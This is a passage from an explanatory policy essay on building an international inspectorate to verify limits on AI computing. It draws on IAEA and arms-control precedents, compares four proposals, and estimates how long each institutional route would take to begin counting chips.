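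The ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how much it would help inspectors. Every count of chips depends on the hardware list, while a public database is less useful because a state can keep its most important activities out of it. A treaty would presumably raise the list's rating by creating an authority that could demand the list.

Krawec did not test any of the tools, and her ratings are one researcher's judgments. She suggests building the database as a future project. The obvious next experiment is to have several data centres fill in the hardware list and measure how long that takes, how many errors the lists contain and how quickly they go out of date.

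### Who has inspected whom

There are four main ways to use the IAEA:

- give its inspectors the AI task
- lend some of its staff to a new organisation
- copy its procedures and training without taking its people
- let states inspect each other with methods borrowed from it.

Arms control offers precedents for most of these. Two teams at an Alva Myrdal Centre research event in April 2026 analysed the same 99 verification mechanisms, such as a treaty's provisions for a particular type of inspection. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) found that states inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms. Among the multilateral mechanisms, states inspected each other in 53%, a body created by the treaty did the inspecting in 26%, and an existing outside body did so in 21%.

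Andersson Sundén and colleagues report instead that multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time. The two results match once treaty bodies and outside bodies are added together, which gives 47%. The 99 mechanisms come from 31 agreements in one analysis and 33 in the other.

These percentages are based on few cases. There are only 38 multilateral mechanisms, so 21% means eight, and a treaty with several types of inspection counts several times. The percentages show what negotiators have usually chosen, which may not be what works best.

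Chennery and colleagues found that institutions carried out nine of the 13 challenge verifications, in which one state demands a check on another, although they were responsible for only 21% of all mechanisms. A state probably finds an accusation easier to accept from a neutral body than from a rival.

On the other hand, the most demanding inspections have mostly been between two rivals. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of mechanisms, depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow scored highest: START I with 59, New START with 57 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles with 54. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the IAEA verified, came next with 49, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19.

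The scores depend on weights chosen by Wan and colleagues, who gave the independence of inspectors less weight than depth of access. This probably raises the scores of treaties in which states inspect each other. The scores also measure what a treaty allows, and broad access is of little use if inspectors don't know what to look for. Even so, Wan and colleagues' explanation for the pattern is plausible: Washington and Moscow had the same reasons to demand strict checks and the same ability to carry them out. The United States and China might be in a similar position on AI.

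### Four proposals for an AI inspectorate

The new organisation that Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour would deal with industry much as the OPCW does, and its monitoring would resemble the sensor network that detects nuclear tests. It would continuously monitor data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and its inspectors would investigate anomalies and routinely visit the most important sites. An anomaly in computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because states have tended not to accuse a country that a great power protects. This design might need fewer visits than the monthly schedule. With quarterly visits, 100 sites would need 48 inspectors, each spending 100 days in the field, plus a reserve for anomalies.

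The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also creates its own technical body, under an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China. It supports separate verification by those two countries of each other. At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips, which is closer to permanent staffing than to monthly visits. Because the treaty sets a limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites, it could need thousands of inspectors unless states first moved their chips into a few large sites, as Scher and colleagues propose.

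A slower route appears in Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would grow in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes test the most advanced models.
2. The institutes share data and methods through an international network.
3. Governments agree common standards at AI summits.
4. The agency starts to monitor compliance, beginning with whether companies have published what they promised.
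5. It tries out data centre audits and inspections.

Belfield notes that the IAEA also started small, with safeguards covering only research reactors and small power reactors. He expects the whole process to take years or decades. The gradual approach would give governments time to build trust, but it would leave the part most like nuclear inspection until last. A government that wanted a verified limit on training runs soon would have to begin with the fifth phase.

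In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage supports such an agency and thinks computing supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones. He wrote during the bombing of Iran, which happened even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings there. He concludes that inspectors can establish facts without settling what governments should do about them.

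He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could see that Iran was enriching uranium on a large scale, but not whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb. Similarly, AI inspectors might track the ten largest data centres but find the top 100 much harder, and might not notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature. The Iran deal was meant to keep the country about a year away from a bomb. Brundage thinks a dangerous change in AI could conceivably take hours or less, though he says nobody knows. More inspectors would help with the top 100 data centres, but they would not give governments much more time to respond to a change that happened within hours.

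### How long each route would take

The IAEA's Board approved the model for comprehensive inspection agreements in April 1971, more than 13 years after the agency began work in July 1957. Even at the slowest pace of change that Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe, AI capabilities would go through six cycles in that time.

However, the 13 years are a poor estimate of how long it takes to write inspection rules. For most of that period, no treaty required comprehensive inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the model agreement followed within three years. By then, states had also gained experience from more limited inspections. Baker notes that states would once have considered unannounced inspections an unacceptable violation of sovereignty. An AI treaty could start from the existing nuclear rules, but governments would still have to get used to inspectors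 in data centres.

Giving the task to the IAEA would probably be the slowest route. Its Statute concerns atomic energy, so members would probably have to amend it, and two-thirds of them, or 120 governments, would have to ratify the change. An amendment to enlarge the Board, approved in 1999, had not taken effect 25 years later. The agency would bring a strong reputation for keeping secrets. Baker quotes a 1998 IAEA report that found no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970. But a state angered by an AI inspection could retaliate against nuclear inspectors, putting the agency's existing work at risk.

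At the IAEA's rate of 25 people a year, hiring 144 would take almost six years. A new organisation could be ready sooner, but it would have to recruit much faster. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and the OPCW used the time before the treaty took effect to prepare, so it could begin inspections soon afterwards, in June 1997. Twenty experienced IAEA staff on loan to an AI inspectorate could train recruits and write the first manuals. They would be about 5% of the agency's inspectors, so the IAEA would notice their absence but could manage if the new body paid for replacements.

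Inspections could start soonest if states inspected each other. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, and inspections began the following July. Both countries already had military experts who knew missiles, just as the United States and China already have engineers who know data centres.

The times in this table run from the signing of a treaty to the first routine chip counts. They are rough judgments based on those precedents.

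| Route | Likely time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA inspectors do the work | 5–10 years or more | Amending the Statute and finding the money |
| New body with IAEA staff on loan | 3–4 years | Ratification and recruitment |
| New body that copies IAEA procedures | 4–5 years | Training recruits without experienced colleagues |
| States inspect each other | 6–12 months | Agreeing on access and accepting each other's inspectors |

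The best plan is probably to combine the last three. The United States and China could start by counting chips in each other's data centres under rules adapted from the IAEA's, while a permanent body recruited staff and borrowed a few veteran nuclear inspectors to train them. Chennery and colleagues similarly recommend bilateral oversight in the near term, along with preparation for a later international inspectorate. Other countries would have to trust the two powers' findings at first, and might refuse to join a treaty that gave them no inspectors of their own.

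The engineering needed to verify what the chips computed would take a few years of serious effort, whichever institution employed the inspectors. Governments could fund that work before they agreed on the institution.
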